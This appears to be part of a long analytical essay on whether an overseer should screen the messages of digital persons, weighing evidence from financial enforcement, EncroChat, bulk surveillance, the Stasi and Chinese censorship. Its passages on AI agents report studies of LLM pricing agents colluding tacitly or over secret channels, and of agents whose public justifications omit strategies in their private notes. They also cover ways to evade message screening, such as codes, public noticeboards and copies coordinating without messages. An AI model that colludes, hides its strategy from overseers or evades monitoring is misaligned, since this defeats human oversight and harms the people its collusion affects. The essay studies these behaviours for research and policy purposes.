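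That campaign has stopped, at least for now. *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that the SEC announced its last such cases in January 2025, with penalties of $600,000 to $12 million, and had brought none like them by March 2026. When firms that had settled earlier asked for the milder terms of January 2025, the SEC refused, according to Cook and Ruppert's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Settlements*.

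The duty to keep records remains. FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, fined the firm Benjamin Edwards $750,000 for failing to supervise or preserve its employees' business texts. According to Mondaq, the firm had banned such texts but had no procedure for checking whether employees obeyed. In *FINRA Enforcement in the SEC's "Back to Basics" Era* (December 2026), Wingfield warned brokers not to conclude from the SEC's new priorities that regulators had stopped caring about the same conduct.

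The fines show that a rule about recording is hard to enforce when people have other ways to talk. The SEC punished firms for failing to keep records, whatever the messages contained, so the fines aren't evidence that the missing messages involved crimes. Critics complained that the SEC was in effect asking firms to record every hallway conversation. An overseer with access to a whole server could do that, which would leave the residents far fewer ways to talk unrecorded, though they might still hide what they meant.

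### Criminals who thought nobody was reading

EncroChat sold encrypted phones that many criminals believed were safe. French police began investigating the company in 2017, after repeatedly finding its phones during operations against organised crime. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators broke into the network and read messages as users sent them. Europol, the European Union's police agency, reported in 2023 that investigators had intercepted more than 115 million conversations among over 60,000 users, and that police had made 6,558 arrests. Britain's National Crime Agency credited the operation with averting more than 200 threats to life. In these cases reading messages gave police time to protect victims before an attack, which a checkpoint often can't do.

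The investigation succeeded partly because the police were looking in the right place. If one message in ten on a network concerned a serious crime, about 99% of the messages flagged by the earlier calculation's crude classifier, with its 0.1% false-alarm rate, would be real cases. The same software would work very well on a group like this one, even though it would overwhelm an overseer of the whole population with false alarms.

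The police found the group through seized phones, which were evidence from the physical world. An overseer of digital persons could likewise use a suspicious purchase to decide whose messages to read. But the EncroChat operation was less narrowly targeted than an ordinary wiretap, because investigators collected messages from the whole network before they knew who most of the users were or whether each had committed a crime. Defendants in several countries challenged the evidence in court.

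AI agents can be just as open when they believe a channel is secret. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents (2026)* describes a bluffing card game in which two players could use a secret channel to help each other cheat. Over 31 games the pair sent 1,869 messages, and 93% of them contained an explicit instruction about strategy. About 80% revealed the sender's cards, and 74% included a promise not to challenge the partner. The researchers sorted the messages with a simple search for word patterns, so an overseer with equally crude software could have caught the pair in every game.

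EncroChat's users and the card players wrote openly because they thought nobody else could read their messages. The police lost that advantage over EncroChat's users within months, when the company discovered the intrusion in June 2020 and told its customers to throw their phones away. A society that openly adopted message screening would give every conspirator the same warning on the first day. Some would still write carelessly, as the currency traders did, but the overseer couldn't rely on that.

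### Searching everybody's telephone records

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American intelligence agencies collected the telephone records of most of the country. These metadata showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported in January 2014 that it could not identify any case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who had no part in planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

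A British review was more favourable. In August 2016 the barrister David Anderson reported on four powers that let the intelligence agencies collect data in bulk, including the content of some messages. He found a proven operational case for three, and a distinct but unproven case for the fourth, hacking many devices at once. He also concluded that other methods of getting the same information were often slower, more dangerous or more intrusive.

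The two reviews' findings conflict less than they seem to. The American board asked whether one programme of domestic telephone records had changed the outcome of terrorism cases. The British review covered several kinds of data and more uses, including defence against cyberattacks and work overseas. The reviewers judged whether the powers were useful and left Parliament to decide whether they were worth the intrusion. They relied heavily on about 60 case studies that the agencies supplied, and agencies naturally choose their successes, though the reviewers could check secret documents behind them.

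Neither review tested whether screening everybody's conversations would uncover plots by people unknown to the agencies. The British agencies searched what they collected and read only a small part of it, often starting from a name or address they already knew. The American programme also started from phone numbers that analysts had linked to terrorism. Similarly, bank reports help investigators fill in an existing case more often than they start a new one.

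In July 2014 the American board examined another programme, which collected the content of messages to and from chosen foreigners abroad. The board reported about 30 cases in which this programme had provided the first lead to unknown suspects or plots. Reading the messages of selected people therefore has a better record of discovering new threats than collecting everybody's call records. A modern classifier can read content on a scale that no agency could in 2014, so the results of the old programmes may understate what total screening could find, but they are still a poor reason to expect it to find most plots.

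### High prices without a conversation

Some harmful coordination leaves no messages to read. Suppose Ines and Tomas own rival shops that sell the same kind of pump to humans. Each would like both shops to charge a high price, but each could win customers by charging less. If they emailed each other to fix prices, a classifier could catch them. But they may also reach the high price by watching each other's price lists and learning that every cut starts a price war.

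Economists study this with simulated shops. In one common version, an item costs $1 to make. If two shops compete, each charges about $1.47, and neither can earn more by changing its price alone. A single owner of both shops would charge about $1.93. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that two simple programs that learned to set prices by trial and error could settle above the competitive price without communicating. When one program cut its price, the other punished it with cuts of its own, and prices then gradually rose again.

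Those programs needed long training, but language models don't. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two shops a pricing agent and told it in plain English to earn as much as possible in the long run. The agents saw both shops' past prices and could not otherwise communicate. Nobody told them to collude, or that their rival was a program. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Adding a reminder that a lower price sells more reduced prices, but they remained above that level. In an August 2026 revision, Fish and colleagues found that the results still held with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

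The researchers also examined the notes that each agent wrote to itself. Agents often worried about price wars, so the researchers reset some runs to an earlier point and replaced the notes with text urging the agent to avoid one, after which the agents set higher prices. An overseer who screened messages would have found nothing in these experiments, because the agents sent none. An overseer who read the private notes would have found worries about price wars, which are normal for any sensible business.

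Reading an agent's reasoning might not reveal whether it is colluding either. *Faithful yet Collusive (2026)* compared what pricing agents wrote about their decisions with how they set prices. GPT-5's reasoning matched its behaviour closely, yet its prices stayed above the competitive level. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements (2026)* altered the internal activity of a small model to make it compete or collude, and the model's profits ranged from almost the competitive level to 78% of the way to a monopoly's. A second model read the agent's reasoning and put the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout. A panel of seven models did no better at telling competition from collusion.

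High prices don't prove a tacit deal, however. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, point out that a cartel lasts only if its members punish anyone who cheats. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price, and compared the rival's behavior there with its behavior in the original. The simple learning programs punished the cut, as Calvano and colleagues had found. Of nine language models that set prices without special training, only one punished it. When the others seemed to collude, it was mostly because they followed rules that depended on the size of the currency unit, so multiplying every price by ten could make the same market look more or less collusive.

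This test would be awkward to use on digital persons. To find out how Tomas would react to a price cut, the overseer would have to copy him into a false market, and the copy would be a person too. The copy might refuse to take part, and the overseer could not decently delete him afterwards.

A less drastic method is to examine prices. Idowu and colleagues describe how regulators search bids in electricity markets and public procurement for signs of collusion, such as prices that bunch together, and then investigate the bidders involved. Prices offered to outside customers are external acts, so an overseer who monitors only external acts can check them as well as one who reads messages. If digital persons sell only to each other, the overseer would need payment records or published price lists.

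An overseer that finds high prices may not be able to act on them. Most competition law forbids agreements between sellers, but tacit coordination is largely legal because it is hard to distinguish from shops reacting sensibly to each other. Messages can show that two sellers made a deal or help to clear sellers who didn't, so screening them is more useful here for establishing guilt than for finding the harm.

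A society could also make high prices harder to sustain. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two patient agents built on the same model charged 22% more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 10% when one agent was patient and the other cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less information about its rival's prices. Adding a third seller raised the markup to 36%, but it fell to 11% with four sellers and 3% with five. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely lowered prices, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

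These experiments concern shops, and nobody has shown that minds could tacitly coordinate an attack in the same way. Sellers can learn from small mistakes because they set prices repeatedly and see the results each time, whereas people who plan to cut a town's power get one attempt.

### Copies who choose alike

People who are alike may be able to coordinate even on the first attempt. Suppose two players each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win only if their numbers match. Random choices would match once in 100 tries, but many humans choose 1, 50 or 100 because those numbers stand out. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models problems of this kind. The models often matched each other's choices as well as humans did, and models from one family matched more often than mixed groups. The models did worse when the obvious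 answer depended on human culture. Letting a model reason for longer did not help.

Copies of Ines would share her entire past up to the moment of copying. If each wanted to join a strike and had to guess the day, they might all think of the anniversary of some old quarrel with the server company. Her friends would find that day much harder to guess.

Copies might also trust each other without exchanging promises. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A player who knows the other is her exact copy may reason that they will choose the same way, so she should cooperate. Philosophers dispute this reasoning because her choice doesn't cause the copy's.

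Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested how language models act when told how similar they are to the other player. Six of the nine models always betrayed a player who was 0% similar and always cooperated with one who was 100% similar. Most of this change had happened by 60% to 80% similarity. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini betrayed at every level, GPT-4o chose largely at random, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity but never at 100%. Copies therefore won't necessarily cooperate, since copies that all reject the argument for cooperating with similar players will all betray.

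Cooperation also became harder with more players. Kundu and colleagues give a formula that helps explain why. Suppose each player thinks every other player would copy her change of mind with probability *b*. In a stable outcome among *n* such players, each can fall short of what they could get by all choosing the same action by at most a fraction 1 − *b*<sup>*n* − 1</sup> of the gap between the best and worst possible results. If *b* is 0.99, this limit is 1% of the gap for two players and about 63% for 100. These are worst cases, but they show that members of a large group must be extremely alike before their likeness guarantees much.

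An overseer who offered a reward for informing on a conspiracy would face this problem. Friends might race to claim the reward, but copies who reasoned like the six cooperative models might all stay silent without any agreement to do so.

Being alike mainly helps people make the same choice. Most plotters would probably still need messages to divide the work or pass on a discovery, as the agents who attacked Hugging Face did, and screening has its best chance of catching them when they send those messages. But Ines could work out the whole plan alone, copy herself, and let each copy carry out the part she had already assigned. The overseer would have no conversation to read, but might notice the copying or the purchases.

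### Telling agents that somebody is watching

Screening could also prevent harm by deterring people who know about it. Several researchers have tested whether warnings deter pricing agents, with mixed results. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used two sets of instructions from the study by Fish and colleagues. He measured prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Under instructions that stressed profitability, warning the agents that the market was monitored lowered the average from 0.57 to 0.24, though prices in six of the seven runs were still above the competitive level. Under the other instructions, which mentioned that lower prices sell more, prices were already slightly below the competitive level and the warning did not reduce them.

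Changing what the agents earned worked better. Garra subtracted a penalty from their profits that grew as they kept overcharging, without telling them the rule. The average under the first instructions fell to 0.08, close to full competition. Adding a seller that chose its prices at random pushed prices even lower. Garra used one model and only seven runs for each condition, so the exact figures may not replicate.

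*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* compared warning agents that their behaviour would be monitored with warning them that their thoughts would be. The agents' extra profit, on a similar scale, was 0.44 with no warning or a warning about thoughts alone, and 0.28 with a warning about behaviour or about both. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the differences could be due to chance. Agents whose instructions hinted at collusive practices colluded more when told that their thoughts would be monitored, but a model's review of their reasoning found no noticeable change.

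In that study, another copy of the model acted as a warden and imposed fines, but these reduced extra profit only to 0.39. The fines were usually a few per cent of profits, about as large as Garra's penalties for the agents that had charged the most. The results may differ because Garra's penalties followed a fixed rule tied to the overcharge, which an agent could learn from, while the warden judged each case individually.

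Some overseers also intervene. Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, tested three methods on three models: recording an agent's price, asking the agent to revise it once, and vetoing it. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level, and requests for revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's below it. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices too high under every method, and tended to set them just under whatever limit it met.

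The agents also explained themselves in three places: private notes, a public justification, and a form on which they could declare what they were doing. Their public justifications sometimes left out strategies that appeared in the notes, and the notes did not always make the strategy clear. The form was the most informative of the three, but none was reliable.

Digital persons would have more to lose than these agents, which faced no prison and had no reputation to protect, so a warning might deter them more. They would also have more reason to learn what the overseer looks for. The experiments suggest that the response would vary between kinds of mind, so an overseer that tested its methods only on uploaded humans could get a very different result with AIs.

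## What is lost when messages are read

Screening would stop some plots, but nearly everyone whose messages it covered would be innocent. Most of them would never hear from a reviewer, yet they would all lose the ability to talk in private. Defenders of private conversation say that it helps people think and form groups, and that they may one day need it to organise against the overseer.

### Trying out half-formed ideas

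The American law professor Neil Richards argued in a 2008 article, *Intellectual Privacy*, and later in a book that people develop new ideas by reading freely and confiding in a few people they trust, long before they are ready to defend the ideas in public. If they think somebody is watching, he argued, they keep to safe subjects, and society never finds out which ideas it has lost.

Suppose Ines, the engineer from the virtual town, wants to know how a saboteur could disable the server's cooling system so that she can design one that nobody can disable. A good classifier should flag that question. Ines can guess that it will, so she may not ask, and the weakness remains. How often she holds back probably depends on how often harmless messages cause trouble. The crude classifier described earlier would flag her about once a day. One that wrongly flagged one harmless message in a million would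 flag her about once in 1,000 days, and she might stop thinking about being flagged.

The best-known attempt to measure this kind of caution used Wikipedia. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealing how widely it monitored the internet. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tested whether the news changed what people read by comparing traffic to 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the disclosures. The articles included "car bomb", "jihad" and "Taliban", according to The Washington Times (2016). Traffic fell by nearly 30%, according to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary by the research group where Penney was a fellow. It fell further for topics that survey respondents had rated as especially sensitive.

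A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The news reached nearly everyone at once, so Penney had no similar group of readers who hadn't heard it. The Boston Marathon bombing had drawn attention to terrorism two months earlier, so part of the fall could be readers losing interest. Penney noted that the effect interacts with wars and other dramatic events.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar pattern in Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries. After June 2013, people searched less for terms that raters thought might get the searcher into trouble with the US government. Outside the United States, people also searched less for personally sensitive terms, which a loss of interest in terrorism would not explain. However, both studies depend on the same month's news and measured what people looked up by themselves. They are fair evidence that people avoid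 sensitive subjects when they think somebody is watching, but they don't show how much useful thinking is lost or what happens to conversation.

Some ideas develop well in public. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone to look for a new proof of a theorem in the comments on his blog, and the volunteers found one within weeks. But a volunteer who posted a bad idea risked only embarrassment, and anyone could work privately before posting. Residents under screening would risk more than embarrassment and could not work privately first. Richards's argument is therefore most convincing for ideas that might alarm or annoy the overseer. Ines would probably design pumps much as before, but she might never suggest a better way to check on the monitors.

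### Joining an unpopular group

In 1956 the attorney general of Alabama tried to drive the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which campaigned against racial segregation, out of the state. A state judge ordered the NAACP to hand over the names and addresses of its Alabama members. It produced most of the other records he wanted but refused to give up the list, and he fined it $100,000.

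In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Alabama could not force the NAACP to hand over its membership lists. Members whose names had become public had lost their jobs and faced threats of violence. The justices reasoned that people who expect such reprisals will leave a group or never join it, so a state can restrict freedom of association merely by making a group identify its members.

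Alabama had asked only for names. An overseer that read all messages would get the names without asking, along with everything the members had said to each other. If the overseer kept what it read secret, members would be safe from hostile neighbours and employers, who were the main danger in Alabama. They would still have to trust every official with access, and the overseer might have its own reasons to punish them.

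The right has limits, however. In 1928 the same court had let New York require the Ku Klux Klan to file a list of its members. In 1958 the justices distinguished that case by citing the Klan's record of violence and intimidation. New York knew from the Klan's acts that it was dangerous, and had not needed to open everybody's letters to find out which groups were. Together, the two cases give more support to investigating a group after its members have done something to justify it than to searching all groups for signs that they might.

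Boing Boing's *How East Germany's Stasi tried to drive activists insane* (2017) reports that one in 60 East Germans was informing for the Stasi, the country's secret police, at its peak. The number of informers per head varied from county to county, which allowed economists to estimate the harm the spying had done.

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compares neighbouring counties on either side of East Germany's internal district borders. The Stasi ran its recruitment through district offices, so two similar counties could end up with different numbers of informers. The paper combines this comparison with instrumental variables, a method that uses only the differences in spying that arose from how the Stasi was organised and ignores those that might reflect local conditions. Figures from the 1920s and early 1930s don't suggest that the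 heavily watched counties were falling behind before Germany's division.

After reunification, people in counties that once had more informers trusted each other and their institutions less. They also had lower incomes, were more likely to be unemployed and were less likely to work for themselves. IZA's *The Long Shadow of Stasi Spying*, which summarises an early version of the research, suggests that fewer people worked for themselves because it is hard to run a business without trusting customers and suppliers. The early version also estimated that election turnout would have been 1.8 percentage points higher without any spying.

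That version, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), also found fewer patents per head in heavily watched counties, which would support Richards's argument about new ideas. But the economists revised it substantially before publication, and the abstract of the final version doesn't mention patents. The effects on trust, unemployment and self-employment appear in both versions, so they deserve more weight than the patent finding.

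It is less clear that message screening would have the same effects, because the Stasi did far more than listen. It spread rumours about informers so that activists would suspect one another, according to Boing Boing. According to *The Stasi Files Unveiled*, informers were most common in cultural, church and opposition groups and usually didn't know who else was informing, so they often reported on each other. People who opened their files after 1990 sometimes found that a friend or husband had betrayed them.

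A classifier can screen Ines's messages without her husband informing on her. Digital persons whose messages are screened might therefore keep trusting each other while losing trust in the overseer. They would lose that advantage if the overseer also recruited informers, perhaps because it could no longer understand their coded messages.

### Organising against the overseer

If an overseer starts to mistreat digital persons, they might want to strike, or to appeal together to a court. Like the four rebels in Chwe's example, each would need to know that others would join in. An overseer who reads their messages can find the organisers first. This third argument for private messages would apply even to digital persons who didn't mind strangers reading their messages, as long as they sometimes needed to act together.

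Chinese censorship gives some idea of what a government does when it can read what citizens write to each other. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts built a system that downloaded social media posts before the censors reached them, then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. In the first half of 2011 they collected 3,674,698 posts from 1,382 websites, on 85 topics ranging from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game, and selected 127,283 at random for closer analysis.

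They found that harsh criticism of the state and its leaders did not make a post more likely to disappear. Censors were much more interested in posts that might lead people to act together, whether or not the posts were about politics. Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship, summarises the figures. When an event with the potential for collective action caused a burst of posts, the share that censors removed rose by an average of 27%. It fell by 1% for bursts about government policy and by 4% for bursts about other news. During events with the potential for collective action, censors removed about 80% of posts, whether they supported or criticised the state, compared with about 10% on other topics.

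According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*, posts about Ai Weiwei multiplied after the police arrested him in April 2011, and censorship rose sharply. King attributed the censorship to the risk of protests. In a later experiment, his team submitted its own posts to about 100 Chinese sites and got similar results.

*Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts this account of the censors' aims with research suggesting that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The 2013 study also couldn't include criticism that people had been too frightened to post, or that keyword filters had blocked beforehand. Its posts date from before Xi Jinping came to power, so they may be a poor guide to what Chinese censors tolerate now.

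Even so, the finding matters for digital persons. If an overseer could suppress organising while allowing complaints, residents' freedom to complain would not mean they were free to resist. A visitor to the virtual town who heard people insulting the overseer over lunch might wrongly conclude that all was well.

King and colleagues also describe how the Chinese government justifies limits on communication between citizens as protection against chaos and disorder. An overseer of digital persons could give the same reason and might sincerely believe it. But screening looks for people who are planning to act together, which includes people planning to resist, so a classifier built to find conspirators would need very little change to find strikers.

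The strikers would probably be easier to catch than a small group. The strict classifier described earlier has only a 23% chance of flagging a small group that exchanges five messages. If a strike takes 200 messages to arrange, the chance is above 99.99%, again assuming that each message has an independent chance of being flagged. Movements with more support are harder to hide because they involve more people and so need more messages.

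However, people can sometimes resist even when they can't confer unobserved. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German police let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Monday services at a Leipzig church had given protesters a well-known time and place to gather, so they didn't have to arrange each meeting in secret. The Stasi could read letters and plant informers, but it couldn't stop people from seeing the size of the crowd. According to Boing Boing, small circles of trust also helped activists withstand the Stasi.

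The marchers had advantages that digital persons might lack. The Soviet Union had made clear that it would not send troops to save the government, and the local authorities hesitated to shoot. An overseer with control of the hardware could pause a crowd without hurting anyone. Private messages wouldn't prevent that, but they would help residents prepare a strike or get evidence to a human court before the overseer knew there was anything to stop. The residents would still need some means of pressure, such as refusing to work.

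An overseer that turned abusive might start reading messages whatever the rules said, but it would first have to build the classifiers, break any encryption and hire reviewers, and somebody might notice. An overseer that already had all this could turn abusive without doing anything visibly new.

The same private sphere would also help residents plot against a fair overseer. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how likely an overseer is to become abusive and how long the abuse would last, compared with the harm undetected plots would do.

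### Nowhere unrecorded to meet

The West German diplomat Günter Gaus called East Germany a "niche society" because people withdrew into families, garden plots and small groups of friends. The Stasi got into some of these niches but not most of them, so studies of East Germany measure the effects of surveillance on people who still had places to talk unobserved.

Under complete message screening, digital persons would have nowhere. Ines and her husband couldn't have a quarrel without creating a transcript.

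The overseer could also keep the transcripts indefinitely. People usually forget one another's remarks, and witnesses later disagree about them, but an overseer that stored every message could judge old jokes by rules made later. Digital persons may live a very long time, and the faster they run, the more of their lives would be recorded each calendar year. Even if Ines trusted the present overseer completely, she would have to wonder whether she could trust its successors with the transcripts.

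Copying adds a danger that no human has faced. An overseer unsure what Ines meant by a remark could run a copy of her and question it about the remark. This would wrong the copy, and most societies would presumably forbid it, but an abusive overseer might do it in secret.

The loss would be much smaller if digital persons had even one private channel. The evidence from humans may therefore be roughly right about the loss from reading only some things, even if it understates the loss from reading everything.

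### Letters between prisoners

Prisoners also live in a closed place that somebody else controls, and American law lets officials restrict what they write to each other. In the leading case, *Turner v. Safley* (1987), Missouri prisoners challenged a rule about letters between inmates of different prisons. The rule let them write to close relatives and about legal matters, but the staff responsible for each inmate had to approve any other correspondence. At the Renz prison, on which the case focused, inmates in practice could not write to inmates outside their families. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule by five votes to four.

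The majority held that a prison rule may limit constitutional rights if it is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose of imprisonment. Officials testified that inmates could use letters to plan escapes and arrange assaults, and that keeping gang members apart was an important way to control gangs. Renz also housed people who needed protection from inmates elsewhere. The rule left prisoners free to write to people outside. The majority thought freer correspondence between prisons would make guards and other inmates less safe. The dissenters wanted proof that letters had led to an escape plot, an uprising or gang violence at Renz, but the majority thought a logical connection was enough.

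The prisoners had suggested that officials could read the letters instead of forbidding them. The majority rejected this because staff couldn't read every letter, and because prisoners could easily write in code. The case is an awkward precedent for message screening, because the court doubted that reading would work and allowed a harsher restriction instead. Software could read every message, but it might not detect codes. An overseer who followed the court's reasoning might start by reading messages, find that residents had begun to use codes, and then decide who could write to whom.

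Much of the court's reasoning does not fit people who have committed no crime. The court called communication with other felons "a potential spur to criminal behavior" and mentioned parole rules that forbid released prisoners to associate with known criminals without permission. Those rules apply only to people whom a court has convicted.

The U.S. Supreme Court has also been stricter when restrictions on prisoners' mail affect people who aren't prisoners. In an earlier case, it struck down censorship of letters between prisoners and the public because of those people's rights. In 1989 it kept that stricter test for personal letters that prisoners send out. When it upheld a ban on interviews between journalists and individual inmates, it gave weight to prisoners' other ways of communicating, but said that this would be an "unimpressive" justification for limiting conversation among the general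 public. Ines and her friends are members of the public, and complete screening would leave them no other way to talk.

A state closes a prison because it has decided to confine the people inside, while digital persons live on servers because they can't live anywhere else. An overseer could still argue that the danger comes from the place, whatever its residents have done. The court stressed that a prison is a closed environment, where one inmate's freedom affects everybody's safety, and a crowded server is also closed. But if living on a server were enough to put digital persons in custody, they would be in custody from birth.

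The *Turner* majority also deferred to prison officials because running a prison is difficult and judges have little experience of it. Deferring in the same way to an overseer of digital persons would weaken the courts, which are among the few institutions able to restrain that overseer. *Turner* could reasonably apply if a court had convicted a digital person of conspiracy and the overseer wanted to read or stop that person's letters to former accomplices, but it is a poor basis for reading everyone else's letters.

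### What privacy has sheltered

Privacy has also protected people who deserved no protection. In 1868 the Supreme Court of North Carolina refused to punish a man who had struck his wife three times with a switch. The judges thought that exposing family life to public view would do more harm than violence they considered trifling, though they did not claim that he had a right to hit her. Feminist lawyers such as Catharine MacKinnon have since argued that legal respect for privacy often leaves the weaker person alone with the stronger one.

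An overseer who reads nothing could repeat that court's mistake. Such an overseer would miss threats, fraud and attempts to rewrite somebody's goals, as well as most internal harm. Victims could report many of these themselves, since the person who receives a threat has a copy and can show it to the overseer without exposing anyone else's messages. But some victims would be too frightened, and others might blame themselves or not realise what somebody was doing to them until it had changed them. Screening could reach these victims, who might otherwise get no help.

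Reading messages could also save lives. The British police credited their reading of EncroChat messages with averting more than 200 threats to life, and those potential victims have as strong a claim to protection as anyone whose conversations the police read. Defenders of private messages have to argue that an overseer could protect most such people in other ways, or that it would eventually do more harm with the power to read messages than it prevented, and neither is certain. It isn't enough for them to say that most conversations are innocent.

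Privacy from the overseer is also different from privacy within a household. The woman in North Carolina needed somebody to come when she called and a court that took her side. She might have gained little if the state had read her letters, because its judges already knew about the beating and did nothing. Message screening helps the weak only if the screeners are willing to act for them.

### Safety measures and the welfare of AIs

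Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims examined a similar conflict in present-day AI in *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025). Developers try to keep AI systems safe by confining, deceiving, watching and altering them, all of which would raise serious ethical questions if done to humans. The paper concludes that the tension between safety and welfare is moderately strong, and recommends looking for measures that make AI safer and protect AIs' welfare. MINT's review *AI Welfare* calls the identification of this tension the sharpest conceptual contribution of the recent literature.

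In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) illustrate the problem with an imaginary emulation called Emma, whom a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company constantly monitors her thoughts and behaviour. It usually doesn't tell her, because it wants to know how she behaves when she believes nobody is watching. When she begins to think that humans should not dominate AIs, the company deletes the belief.

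Emma's copies can talk to each other, but only in sealed virtual environments that they take for the real world. The company gives them apparent chances to collude, to overthrow humanity or to report one another, and edits their minds whenever they choose badly. The copies experience about 10 billion years of this testing. By the end, they presumably would not organise against the company even if it deserved opposition. If the company had only monitored the copies, it would have learned which ones objected, but it edits their minds so that none of them do.

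Bradley and Saad think the company probably wrongs Emma in the way a totalitarian state would wrong its citizens through extreme digital surveillance. The company might eventually shape her so that she would agree to the monitoring if she knew about it, but they argue that consent obtained through earlier deception and brainwashing doesn't excuse how it treats her. This matters for any society that asks AIs whether they mind message screening, because a firm that trained them could easily get the answer it wanted. Ines could give better evidence of consent if she formed her views before she was uploaded and could choose a server without screening.

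Emma's case is a limited guide to choosing between monitoring designs, because her makers also deceive her, confine her and cause her pain, which makes it hard to tell how much of the wrong comes from the surveillance. Bradley and Saad don't claim that making such minds safe always wrongs them. They reject self-defence as an excuse when a company destroys early versions of Emma, because the company knowingly created the danger. A public overseer that had not created the digital persons under its care could more plausibly claim self-defence.

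Safety measures can serve AIs' interests too. *AI Welfare Risks* argues that restrictions on behaviour could harm AIs with welfare, but treats the conflict with safety as only partial. *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact* reports Carl Shulman's suggestion that an AI takeover could be even worse for AI welfare. AIs that seized power might treat other digital persons as badly as any human overseer would, so those persons could have good reason to want somebody to detect the plot.

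How much digital persons would lose also depends on what kind of minds they are. Recent uploads would probably censor themselves much as humans do. AIs might not, since warnings that they were being monitored had mixed effects on the pricing agents described earlier. The Stasi's damage to trust may have lasted because people remembered being betrayed, and an AI that could delete such memories might recover faster. Nobody knows whether artificial minds would need privacy to think well. Some might work out new ideas entirely in their own thoughts, which neither design monitors, and so have less need to test those ideas on friends.

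Even if an AI doesn't care who reads its messages, monitoring them affects others who write to it. If Ines writes to that AI, the overseer reads her words too. If the overseer became abusive and searched the AI's messages for the names of people who objected to the monitoring, the AI might still not mind.

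## Designs between reading everything and reading nothing

An overseer could learn something about digital persons' messages without reading them all. It could record only who writes to whom, read a suspect's messages with a judge's permission, keep sealed copies in case of a disaster, or send in an inspector that forgets what it has seen. Society could also group residents into private communities with few exits, or rely on them to report each other. All these designs keep the external checkpoints. They differ in what they reveal, what they can stop, and how easily anyone would notice if they failed.

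### Who writes to whom

Metadata would help an overseer most by showing which buyers are in contact. If twenty friends split the purchase of weapon parts, as in the earlier example, an overseer who knew that they wrote to each other every day could treat their payments as one purchase without reading their messages.

Friends often buy similar things, so an overseer who searched everybody's contacts for suspicious groups would flag many harmless ones, such as choirs and engineering firms. It would do better to start with the purchases and look up the buyers' contacts only when several orders could add up to something dangerous. In a society of a billion people who each write regularly to 150 others, the chance that two people picked at random are in contact is about one in seven million. Contact between buyers whose parts fit together is therefore informative, though less so than that figure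 suggests, because colleagues tend to know each other and order the same parts. A separate body could hold the contact records and answer only questions about particular buyers.

Metadata reveal more than they seem to. For a study published in 2016, Jonathan Mayer and colleagues at Stanford collected telephone records from more than 800 volunteers. From the numbers one volunteer had called, they correctly inferred that he had a heart condition. Bostrom and Shulman imagine an AI that could infer a person's thoughts from their public behaviour, and suggest that it might violate that person's privacy merely by thinking. An overseer with that ability and a record of everybody's contacts might not need to read the messages.

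Plotters could avoid creating a record that connected writer and intended reader by posting on a noticeboard that thousands of people read. Copies of the same digital person might coordinate without writing at all. Investigators would learn that the system had missed a plot if they caught a group whose members had no recorded contact. Researchers are still working out how to detect collusion from partial records, even among present AI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, a call for proposals, offers funding for detection methods, ideally with tools that preserve privacy.

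### Reading after an alarm

The overseer could leave messages alone until an external checkpoint flagged an act, then ask a judge for permission to read the messages of the person responsible. If the checkpoint flagged Ines's order for a motor, her messages might reveal the nineteen friends who had ordered the other parts. Police found EncroChat's users in a similar way, starting with phones they had seized.

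After an alarm, a warrant can help investigators identify accomplices, but it can't make the first alarm more likely. If separate checks have only an 18% chance of flagging any of the twenty payments, then nobody requests a warrant in the other 82% of cases. The checkpoint also can't send every alarm to a judge. If a billion people each made one small payment a day and the software flagged 1% of them, judges would face ten million requests a day. Inspectors would have to dismiss nearly all of these alarms using only the purchase records.

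The alarm may also come late, when the plotters have finished talking and are ordering their last part. The overseer would have to hold the order while the judge decided, and if the plotters ran fast, the judge would have to run equally fast.

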